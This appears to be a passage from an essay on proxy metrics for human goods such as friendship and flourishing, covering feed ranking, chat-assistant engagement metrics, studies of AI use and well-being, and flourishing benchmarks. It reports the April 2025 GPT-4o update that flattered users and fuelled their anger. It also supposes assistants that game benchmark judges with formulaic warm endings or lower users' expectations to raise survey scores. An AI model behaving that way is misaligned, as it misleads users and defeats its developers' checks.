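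Those are real improvements for users, but a company that picks survey questions by how well they predict visits will end up with a survey that resembles a visit count. The question about whether the time was well spent is closer to what matters in a person's life, but it predicted visits less well.

### Why friendship is hard to count

The questions in these surveys are about posts, and someone can enjoy every post in her feed without having a friend. Aristotle held that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake and that each knows this about the other, and a count of messages doesn't measure either condition.

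Suppose a widow receives the comment "Thinking of you and your family today" on the anniversary of her husband's death. It may come from a friend who sat with him in hospital, an estate agent who hopes to sell her house, or an acquaintance who tapped a suggested reply. The comment would earn the same points in each case, before any adjustment for closeness, but the cases differ in why the person wrote it, what the two have been through together, and whether she would do the same for them. The meaning of a simple reaction can also change. Facebook's staff noticed that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

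Some acts of friendship produce no data. A good friend may notice that a post is a cry for help and drive over instead of commenting, or may say nothing about an embarrassing photo.

Counts of comments and shares still carry some information about friendship. People who exchange long messages every week are more likely to be close than people who never do. But the link gets weaker if an app is designed to raise the count. A birthday greeting used to show that the sender had remembered the date, but it shows much less once the app sends a reminder and suggests the wording.

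### What surveys of closeness and loneliness add

People mostly seem to know who their friends are, so a company can ask them. Their answers can draw on years of shared history that no platform has recorded. Facebook learned something important this way before the 2018 launch, when people said in a survey that who interacted with them mattered more than how.

Meta's *Friend bubbles* (2026) describes a feature that marks short videos a user's friends have liked. To help choose the videos and which friends to show, Meta now asks randomly chosen users whether they feel close to a particular person in real life. It trains a model on the answers and applies it every week to trillions of connections. A second model predicts closeness from likes, comments and reshares. But Meta ranks these videos to maximise engagement, and it reports success mainly as more watching, more interaction and higher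 interest ratings. It does not report whether the videos made anyone closer.

Closeness surveys are also limited because usually only one of the two people answers, and that person may be wrong about how much the other cares. Surveying both would help. Loneliness questionnaires measure something different, such as how often a person feels left out or lacks company, so a fall in loneliness, though good in itself, is only indirect evidence about friendship. Someone with devoted friends may feel lonely after moving to a new city, and someone else may feel less lonely because of a new job or a chatbot without gaining a friend.

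Meta could test the 2018 promise properly with tools it already has. It could choose pairs of friends at random, show each friend more of the other's news for six months, and then ask both whether they feel closer and how often they have met. It could use the answers, like end-of-term exam results for an AI tutor, to decide whether to keep a ranking algorithm.

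## Sessions, minutes and approval in AI chat assistants

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT has no feed to rank, but its maker can steer it by similar numbers, such as how often people come back, how long each session lasts and how many answers get a thumbs-up instead of a thumbs-down. The maker can train the model to raise one of these numbers. It can also run an A/B test, giving two versions of the assistant to different groups of users and keeping the one with the better numbers. A company that chooses every update this way pushes its assistant towards whatever raises the numbers, even though the test itself gives the model no reward.

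A session count can mislead. Suppose a woman brings n problems a month to an assistant, needs r sessions to solve each one, and opens the app another h times out of habit. The company sees only the total, S = nr + h. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Change to the assistant | n | r | h | Sessions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Better answers | 10 | 1.1 | 5 | 16 |
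| Better answers, and she brings more problems | 14 | 1.1 | 5 | 20.4 |
| Worse answers | 10 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| More flattery | 10 | 1.5 | 12 | 27 |

Better answers lower a user's session count at first, because she needs fewer repeat visits. If she then trusts the assistant with more problems, the count ends up almost where it started. Worse answers and flattery both raise it. She may give up on an assistant that keeps getting things wrong, and the count would then fall to reflect its poor answers, but that could take months. Session length has a similar flaw, since a long session may be an absorbing lesson or a struggle to get a straight answer.

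A thumbs-up is closer to a judgement of quality than a count of sessions or minutes is, but users usually give it when they read an answer, before they find out whether the advice works. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, looked for conversations that might undermine a user's own judgement. These were rare and mostly involved people repeatedly seeking guidance on emotionally charged personal decisions. Users tended to rate them well in the moment, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the answers.

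### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

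OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

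The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline on fixed sets of questions about things like mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

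The A/B test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Such a test can show that the training worked, but not whether its goal was a good one. Similarly, in reward-model overoptimisation, the proxy score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. The offline tests didn't depend on users' approval, but they didn't check for sycophancy, and only the expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour seemed wrong.

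OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that goes wrong within weeks, but it seems less likely to help with flattery that someone enjoys for years. OpenAI's second promise was stronger. It said it would block a release on the basis of qualitative judgements even when the A/B test looks good. This is close to what Nguyen calls the controlled use of a proxy, provided that the company keeps to it when a popular update is awaiting release.

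### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim at

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company wrote that it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also began reminding users in long sessions to take breaks. It said that ChatGPT should help users think through high-stakes personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving them an answer.

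The same post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It adds that people who get real help will want to subscribe long term. So OpenAI has given up minutes as a proxy but kept visits. There is a reasonable case for this, because people can leave even a habit-forming app at any time, and most don't return for years to something that never helps them. But visits can also come from habit or flattery, as in the invented example, and the company still gains from them.

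Helping users do what they came to do is a better aim than increasing usage or approval, but it is harder to measure. Software can detect that a conversation has ended, but it can't easily determine whether the user got her answer or gave up.

In a study of how people use Claude for emotional needs, Anthropic said that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection". This describes the product's purpose but doesn't specify which metrics the company should try to raise. Anthropic has also begun to ask users directly how their lives are going, which visit counts and thumbs-up ratings cannot measure.

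### Surveys of people who already use AI

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) matched users' answers about their lives with records of how they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. In March, just under 70 per cent said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

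On Claude's main app, people with more active minutes or more active days did not report noticeably better or worse lives. Well-being was modestly associated with how people approached AI, and those who used it deliberately tended to do better. If these findings are right, a company that tracked only minutes would learn almost nothing about whether its users were flourishing.

The comparison somewhat favours deliberateness over minutes, however, because deliberateness and well-being were both self-reported, while minutes came from the company's records. Someone who answers every question cheerfully will appear both happy and deliberate, but this habit can't affect her recorded minutes. People whose lives are going well may also find it easier to use any technology deliberately. Only 28 per cent of the first sample answered again, and the study had no comparison group of people who don't use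 AI.

凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says that average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 over the six months, while the other three measures barely moved. The steepest drop was in agreement with the statement that one is building new skills and knowledge. Agreement fell by 0.27 points among users aged 18 to 24, three times as much as in the whole sample, and rose slightly among those over 55. In interviews, 25 per cent of the youngest group said that AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7 per cent of people over 45.

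Heavier use was not associated with a larger fall in how capable people felt. People who increased their use of Claude over the six months even felt very slightly more capable. The evidence doesn't support 凤凰网's firm conclusion that AI is not to blame, because everyone in the study was using Claude, and an effect that was equal for light and heavy users would not appear in a comparison between them. Young people may also have felt less capable for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a bad year for finding a first job.

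Other surveys have linked heavier use to both better and worse well-being. A study led by Roy Perlis at Harvard Medical School found that American adults who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. That could mean AI makes people unhappy or that unhappy people turn to AI.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite link in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Among 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, those who used the chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being. But the researchers adapted their intensity scale from one for Facebook, and it covers more than time. Stanford (2026) describes the people who did well as those who used the chatbots intensely and felt pride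 in it or found it meaningful, so a high score partly reflects how much someone likes the app. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the actual chats that 237 people had donated, the positive link disappeared.

People's reasons for using the chatbots mattered more. At the same intensity of use, people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who came for fun or information. Companionship users who were more willing to confide in a chatbot reported lower well-being still, while among everyone else confiding went with very slightly higher well-being.

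This surprised the researchers, because confiding in another person usually does people good. One explanation they suggested, according to Stanford, is that a chatbot can't confide in return. Unhappy people may also have more to confide. About 61 per cent of the most revealing conversations involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts, and many of those users were surely in trouble before they opened the app. The result also rests on only about 130 people, the 12 per cent who chose companionship as their main purpose. Roughly half of all participants described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", and under that broader definition of companionship, the link between confiding and lower well-being was no longer statistically significant.

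*Living with AI Companions* (2026), by much of the same team, reports on a second survey of Character.AI users about a year after the first. Of the original 1,182 people, 439 answered both times. Those who kept up intense use, companionship or confiding had lower well-being, and the researchers could explain most of the link by how much less time these people spent with others in person. A year of data is better than a single survey, but the chatbot still may not be the cause. Someone whose friends move away may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more as a result.

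### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers usually separate such explanations by random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They did not assign how long people talked beyond the minimum, and the average was 5.3 minutes a day.

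People who chose to talk for longer ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it is only a correlation. Talking to ChatGPT for longer could make someone lonelier, but a lonely week could just as easily lead someone to talk to it for longer. Average loneliness fell slightly over the trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain the drop.

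The differences between assigned groups are better evidence. People assigned to talk about personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything they liked, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text. These comparisons are still flawed because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for minutes of use, which the assigned version had itself changed. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and the extra talking harms them, adjusting for minutes removes that harm from the result. The voices' advantages also shrank or disappeared among people who used them for longer.

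Five minutes a day is light use, and most of these people had never tried a companion chatbot. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a parallel study of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group of users. A/B tests usually compare averages over all users, which could easily miss harm to that group.

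### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Hardly any participants used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity, and only 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

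The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 SD, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw people in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt more supported (0.10 SD). They worked about as many hours as before. Their mood and broader well-being did not detectably change, so the benefit seems to have been limited to their social lives.

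About 8 per cent of participants said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Another 9 per cent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, while 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives.

This is the best evidence so far on how everyday use of an assistant affects loneliness, but the effect is small and several things could have distorted it. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. The final survey was completed by 86 per cent of the fourteen-day group and 74 per cent of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly its least lonely members,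 the effect would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after correcting for the dropouts, but the correction accounts only for differences they had measured. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out anyone very attached to it.

Two weeks after the break, the 442 people who answered a further survey still showed a difference in loneliness, now 0.16 SD. The fourteen-day group also felt more competent (0.18 SD), a difference that was not detectable when the break ended. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's finding that the amount of use was unrelated to the fall in capability, because comparing light users with heavy ones may miss an effect that appears when people stop altogether. The evidence on competence is weaker than that on loneliness, since it comes from a single late survey that nearly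 30 per cent of the participants didn't answer.

### Who ran the studies and what they can show

Every finding about well-being here, including those from randomised trials, relies on people's reports of their own feelings. The studies differ in what was randomised and in who did the research.

| Study | Randomly assigned | How use related to well-being | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Chat mode and topic | More minutes, more loneliness (not causal) | MIT, with four co-authors from OpenAI |
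| Zhao and colleagues | Length of the break | Longer break, less loneliness (causal) | Three universities |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Almost no link with amount of use | The company that makes Claude |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Higher with intense use, lower with companionship | Two universities |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Nothing | Lower with sustained companionship | Much of the same team |

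The company studies deserve some suspicion, since OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit from the conclusion that the amount of use is harmless. But both studies include findings unfavourable to the company behind them. OpenAI staff put their names to a paper linking longer use of ChatGPT to loneliness, and Anthropic reported that its young users felt they were learning less. Companies also hold usage records that outsiders can seldom get. Anthropic has let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use about 250,000 Claude conversations to study their own research questions. Such access helps, though the conversations don't show what users did afterwards.

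### How the counts mislead

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the engaging voice raised average use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed. OpenAI reports that this voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice. Yet across the whole trial, the people with the most minutes were the loneliest. A rise in minutes can come from a more pleasant way of talking or from a user having a bad month. A company that rewarded minutes would encourage both, while one that simply tried to reduce them might remove a harmless feature that people enjoy.

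Zhao and colleagues also found that people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from the break, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did, perhaps because they had come to use it in more of their routines. OpenAI's break reminders appear during long sessions, so they may not reach someone who has asked ChatGPT a dozen short questions a day for three years.

OpenAI could have learned little about the effect of the break from usage data. One group had become less lonely, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data, the two groups did not differ significantly afterwards in messages, sessions or time. The fourteen-day group did report using AI less than the one-day group.

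OpenAI prefers to ask whether people finished what they came for, but that would also miss the loss of contact with other people. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken gets his answer in one short session and has no reason to come back. By OpenAI's standard the assistant has done its job, and in most respects it has. But last year he would have phoned his sister to ask, and they would have talked for half an hour.

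## Scores for human flourishing as a whole

A measure of people's relationships might have shown that the man with the chicken never called his sister. Several groups now want to go further and judge AI systems by human flourishing, meaning how well people's lives are going in every respect. If the problem with proxies is that they leave out some goods, the obvious fix is to include them, but someone then has to decide how much each good counts.

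### What the surveys ask

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, describe flourishing as an ideal that nobody fully attains, in which every aspect of a person's life is good. Their survey covers six domains with two questions each. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, give the content of the questions:

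| Domain | What the two questions are about |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy one usually feels |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the things one does are worthwhile; whether one understands one's purpose |
| Character | Promoting good in all circumstances; giving up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with one's friendships and relationships; whether they are as satisfying as one would like |
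| Financial security | Worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

VanderWeele chose the first five domains because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. Financial security is on the list as a means to the others. These criteria are close to Mang's requirement that a state promote only widely accepted goods, and a moderate perfectionist could endorse most of the list. The criteria don't determine whether health matters more than friendship.

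The answers are self-reported, which works better for some domains than others. People are probably the best judges of whether they feel happy, but they are worse judges of their own character, so a smug person may well score higher on character than a scrupulous one.

### Flourishing as a technical aim

In May 2026 a group that included researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed that AI developers aim at flourishing when they choose training data, train models and test them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that most work on aligning AI with human aims tries to prevent harm, and that a system can be harmless without doing anyone much good. It compares the field to psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century before it began to study well-being.

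Laukkonen and colleagues think users and communities should choose an assistant's aims, rather than have developers decide what flourishing is. They also think someone who wants an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one. They call this "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition", and warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. The position is attractive, but training needs a signal of success, and the proposal leaves open how a developer should turn many people's accounts of many goods into one signal.

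Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, offer formulas. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and add these up:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The weights ω sum to 1 and represent a society's priorities. The "return on flourishing" of a product or policy is ΔF/C, the change in F divided by the resources used. Ruan and colleagues also propose an objective for AI systems, R = αΠ + βF, where Π stands for profit, engagement or output. They expect β to approach 1 and flourishing to become the dominant aim as AI makes goods abundant. Presumably α would also have to shrink for flourishing to dominate.

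Teubner co-wrote both Harvard papers, but their lists of goods differ. The later list adds the planet and no longer includes character as a separate item, covering it mainly as "moral orientation" within spiritual well-being. Leaving a good off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so choosing the list already involves some weighing, before anyone chooses ω.

Ruan and colleagues know that a sum can hide losses. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. They would not let the company expand the system, because they require that no dimension fall below an agreed threshold, that no affected group suffer an unacceptable loss and that the result hold up under other reasonable weights. They also say that nobody has calibrated the weights or tried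 the framework in the field, and that it is not a "ready-made universal reward function". These safeguards conflict with their equation for R, which has no thresholds. A system that maximised R would accept any loss of friendship if the gains elsewhere were large enough.

### How existing tests grade AI models

Developers can't wait for years of survey results before they release a model, so researchers have built tests that grade what models write. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, by Hilliard and colleagues, covers VanderWeele's six domains plus faith. About 70 per cent of its 1,229 questions have a right answer. Most of those come from older tests, including anatomy and nutrition questions for health and academic philosophy questions for meaning. The other 30 per cent or so are requests for advice. Language models wrote many of these, some by rewording items from a happiness questionnaire.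 Hilliard and colleagues admit that the mix of questions mainly reflects which tests already existed.

Language models also grade the advice. Each judge plays an expert in one domain and works through weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone could act on the answer. Promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100 points, and an answer can earn at most 32.5, so a harmful answer always scores zero. Judges from other domains also grade answers they rate as relevant. If advice about retirement savings mentions talking to one's family, the relationships judge scores it too. Each domain therefore gets one score for right answers, one for advice on its own questions and one for relevant advice on other domains' questions. The benchmark combines the three with a geometric mean, then combines the seven domains the same way.

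In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 28 models, with 72 out of 100, short of the designers' somewhat arbitrary target of 90. Gloo, the technology company behind the benchmark, reports in its *FAI Insights Report* (2026) that the leaders among 36 newer models scored 83 to 84. The average score for faith rose from 35 in the 2025 paper to 80 in June 2026. An increase this large probably reflects changes to the test as well as to the models.

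The scores change in ways that are hard to explain, even when the configuration stays the same. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent. Over the same months, the scores for some of GPT OSS 120B's answers about faith rose from zero to the 70s and 80s on a version of the test with a Christian rubric. OpenAI has published that model's weights, so the model is unlikely to have changed. Gloo found that the faith judge had begun to count many more of the model's answers as relevant, but couldn't explain why.

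HumaneBench, built by the company Building Humane Technology, tests eight principles, including respect for users' attention and healthy relationships. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that the benchmark gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. According to *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025), people graded some answers by hand before three AI models graded the rest. All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria. When the researchers instructed them to disregard people's well-being, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably.

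ImpactBench is the newest and largest of these tests. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes how another AI model plays a teenage or adult user and holds a long conversation with the model being tested, often pushing it towards a failure. A judge model then decides whether one particular behaviour occurred. The suite covers 460 desirable behaviours and 349 undesirable ones. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 per cent. They did worst at supporting users' learning, often doing students' thinking for them. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7 per cent of the time.

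The majority verdict of an outside expert panel matched the judge's in 83.3 per cent of the cases the panel reviewed. But the experts often disagreed with one another, so the panel is an unreliable standard for some behaviours.

All three tests grade a model's answers, not how anyone's life goes. A model earns health points on the Flourishing AI Benchmark for answering anatomy questions correctly, which makes no user healthier. If an assistant had told the man with the chicken to call his sister, a relationships judge might have given it credit whether or not he called. MIT Media Lab writes of its own test that a model can pass a measure of support for autonomy without its users becoming more autonomous. GPT Tutor's hints would probably have scored well with a judge of learning support, but they didn't detectably raise exam scores.

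### Two assistants that change places

Suppose a perfect test scored two assistants on how much they help people with three goods. The numbers are invented.

| | Health | Understanding | Friendship | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 62.4 |
| Assistant B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so one low score lowers the result more. Assistant A scores higher on the arithmetic mean and assistant B on the geometric mean, so their ranking depends on which mean is used.

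Under the arithmetic mean, one more point of friendship always makes up for one point less of health, but under the geometric mean the trade-off depends on the starting scores. If A's friendship score rises from 30 to 31, its health score can fall from 90 to about 87 without lowering the overall score, so a point of friendship is worth about three points of health. For B, whose scores are equal, a point of one is worth about a point of the other.

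Changing the weights has similar effects. If friendship has weight w and the other two goods share the rest equally, A wins with an arithmetic mean when w is below about 0.42, but with a geometric mean only when w is below about 0.30. Between those values, a range that includes equal weights, the winner depends on which mean is used.

The choice of formula can change the order of models on real scores too. In Hilliard and colleagues' 2025 results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than Mistral Small 3 on the published geometric mean, by 56 to 55. With an arithmetic mean of the same seven domain scores, Mistral scores higher, by 57.9 to 57.1. The gap is tiny and each model was tested only once, so this is no evidence that either model is better.

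Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one domain couldn't hide weakness in another. That seems sensible for an assistant that millions of people use for many purposes. But the geometric mean favours all-rounders, so it isn't neutral. Someone who has close friends and wants help with her diet and her chemistry course has good reason to prefer A.

Giving every domain the same weight doesn't avoid the problem either. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it, but the benchmark makes faith a seventh of the score. Without faith, o3 would have scored 78 instead of 72. Domains with equal weights can also differ in how much they affect the ranking. In 2025, models' character scores ranged from 34 to 87 and their happiness scores only from 51 to 72, so character had far more influence on which model ranked first. A large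 part of the character score came from a multiple-choice test of moral scenarios that Gloo now plans to improve or replace.

Moderate perfectionism was supposed to make it unnecessary to assign such weights to different goods. A person can believe that health, understanding and friendship each make a life better without having a view on how many points of one are worth a point of another. Any formula that combines the three into one number sets those weights for her. If a developer only publishes the number, the harm is limited to a questionable ranking, but an assistant trained to raise the number will apply those weights whenever two goods compete for a user's time.

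### Reporting a profile

Defenders of flourishing scores can reply that nobody needs to combine them into a total. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that when tests only ask people which of two chatbots they prefer, a single vote obscures the many qualities of a conversation. ImpactBench reports separate results for 14 areas of life, from creativity to physical health, and says it doesn't name a best model or impose a single weighting.

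A profile is clearly better than a total for someone choosing between assistants, because she can see that A is weak on friendship and decide whether she cares. If one assistant beats another on every good, nobody needs weights to compare them. But that seldom happens with real models, and a company that must release one version to a billion people has to choose a single balance of strengths and weaknesses for all of them. Somebody at the company will decide that a gain in health advice justifies a loss elsewhere, and with a profile that person at least has to decide knowingly.

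People also keep asking for total scores. Despite ImpactBench's stated policy, its public platform shows "model rankings aggregated across the evaluated behavioral metrics", according to Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They found that the rankings depended on the choice of weights. Even a profile contains smaller totals, since each of its 14 areas combines many behaviours that someone had to select and count.

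The thresholds that Ruan and colleagues propose are a useful compromise. A minimum of 50 for every good would reject A and accept B without requiring anyone to decide how much health is worth a loss of friendship. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a minimum of 25 would accept both. But people who couldn't agree on a full set of weights may agree that an assistant shouldn't be terrible for friendship.

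### Letting users set the weights

Laukkonen and colleagues would address the worry about hidden rankings by letting users choose the ranking. If a woman decides that friendship comes first, nobody has imposed a ranking on her. A community could also choose its own, and Gloo's second rubric shows how much that can change the scores. The rubric is based on a Christian account of flourishing, and in June every model scored lower on it than on the general version. GPT OSS 120B beat GPT-5 Mini by 84 to 82 on general flourishing but lost by 70 to 78 on the Christian version. This gap is far bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral, and it comes from disagreement about what is good.

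The reply works best for people who know what they want and can say so in words. "Remind me to ring my sister" is a good instruction and contains no weights. The reply works less well if the product asks for numbers. Few people could say whether friendship deserves 0.30 or 0.42 of their concern, even though the choice between A and B can depend on the answer. Many would probably leave the sliders at the company's defaults, which would then become their ranking. A person who does set friendship to 0.35 has taken a small step towards value capture, since she now has a number for something she used to think about in richer terms.

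Users also can't give weight to a good, such as opera, if the test doesn't measure it.

### Using scores to detect failure

The most convincing reply is that developers should use flourishing scores as an alarm, not a target. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a fall in flourishing could warn early that a system is pursuing the wrong thing. An alarm doesn't require agreement on weights. If friendship drops from 65 to 30 after an update, the developer should find out why, whatever friendship is worth relative to health. Even a crude test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

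For piecemeal support, a separate test for each good may be more useful than one test of everything, because it doesn't require weighing mental health against friendship or faith. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes one such test, which covers conversations about mental health. More than 80 licensed experts helped to build it.

A drop in a score is a warning that someone still has to investigate. GPT-5.1's fall on the character questions might mean that its moral judgement got worse, or that it had trouble with an awkward quiz. A published score may also not remain a useful warning for long. Building Humane Technology hopes to turn its test into a certificate that developers will try to earn, and if customers start to look for the certificate, companies will train for it. VanderWeele and Teubner go further, suggesting that developers train models to direct people towards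 the six domains and use flourishing benchmarks in design. They concede that the metrics will always be imperfect but think them better than the present lack of guardrails. That argument supports having such tests more strongly than it supports training on them.

Training on the Flourishing AI Benchmark could easily go wrong. A model might learn to end its answers with a warm sentence about family, purpose and prayer, because judges from other domains would then score them higher. Tests that the developer never sees, as in StudentBench, would reduce this risk, but several of the current tests are open so that other researchers can check them.

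Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, objects to treating values as targets, however precisely defined. She recalls how eighteenth-century German foresters replanted woods in straight rows to maximise timber. Timber production rose, but the undergrowth disappeared, the soil degraded, and the damage became visible only after several generations. A supporter of flourishing scores could answer that the foresters measured too little, and that a forest index that included birds and soil would have caught the problem. That answer is right about soil but less persuasive for friendship, because part of the value of a friend's phone call is that nobody prompted it to raise a score.

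### Changing the answers without changing the life

A developer could avoid judge models by surveying users and training the assistant to raise their answers. This would measure people's lives more directly than any benchmark does. ADAPT already plans something like this, using weekly reports of how exercise feels as its reward. But an app that sends walking suggestions has few ways to change those reports except by changing how people exercise. A chat assistant has many more ways to change people's answers, because it can talk to them about their lives.

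One of the relationship questions is, in effect, whether a person's relationships are as satisfying as he would like. A lonely man's answer will improve if he makes a friend, but also if he comes to want less from other people. An assistant could lower his expectations over months of sympathetic conversation about how most people are disappointing. He might also start to count the assistant as one of his relationships. VanderWeele and Teubner suspect that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while but make it harder to form friendships later. If so, survey scores from the first few months would favor a product that does harm in the long run.

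Lower expectations can produce a real gain in happiness. If someone stops envying a colleague's house and becomes content with her own, her higher score for life satisfaction is accurate. Of the six domains, happiness is the one where changing how people feel about their lives comes closest to changing the lives themselves. Lower expectations are much less reassuring in the domain of relationships, because someone who becomes content with few friends still has few friends.

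This prediction is based partly on what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval. Nobody has yet shown that an assistant trained on flourishing surveys would behave this way. A fairly easy remedy, which Ruan and colleagues support, is to combine surveys with evidence about what people do. A person whose loneliness score hasn't changed may be spending fewer hours with those she loves, or have fewer people to call when she is ill. Behaviour can mislead too, because more days off sick can mean worse health or better access to care. A researcher who asked the lonely man both how he feels and when he last had dinner with someone would at least notice if only the first answer had improved.

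## State step nudges in Singapore and the charge of paternalism

Philosophers first debated perfectionism as a policy for governments. Singapore's government now promotes health with an AI system, NudgeRank, which picks health prompts for more than 1.1 million people every day. The government also counts people's steps and rewards them for walking. Nearly everyone agrees that health is good, and anyone can ignore a message on a phone, so this looks like the most harmless form of moderate perfectionism. If it is still paternalistic, much of what AI systems do for people's good probably is too.

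### The app and its rewards

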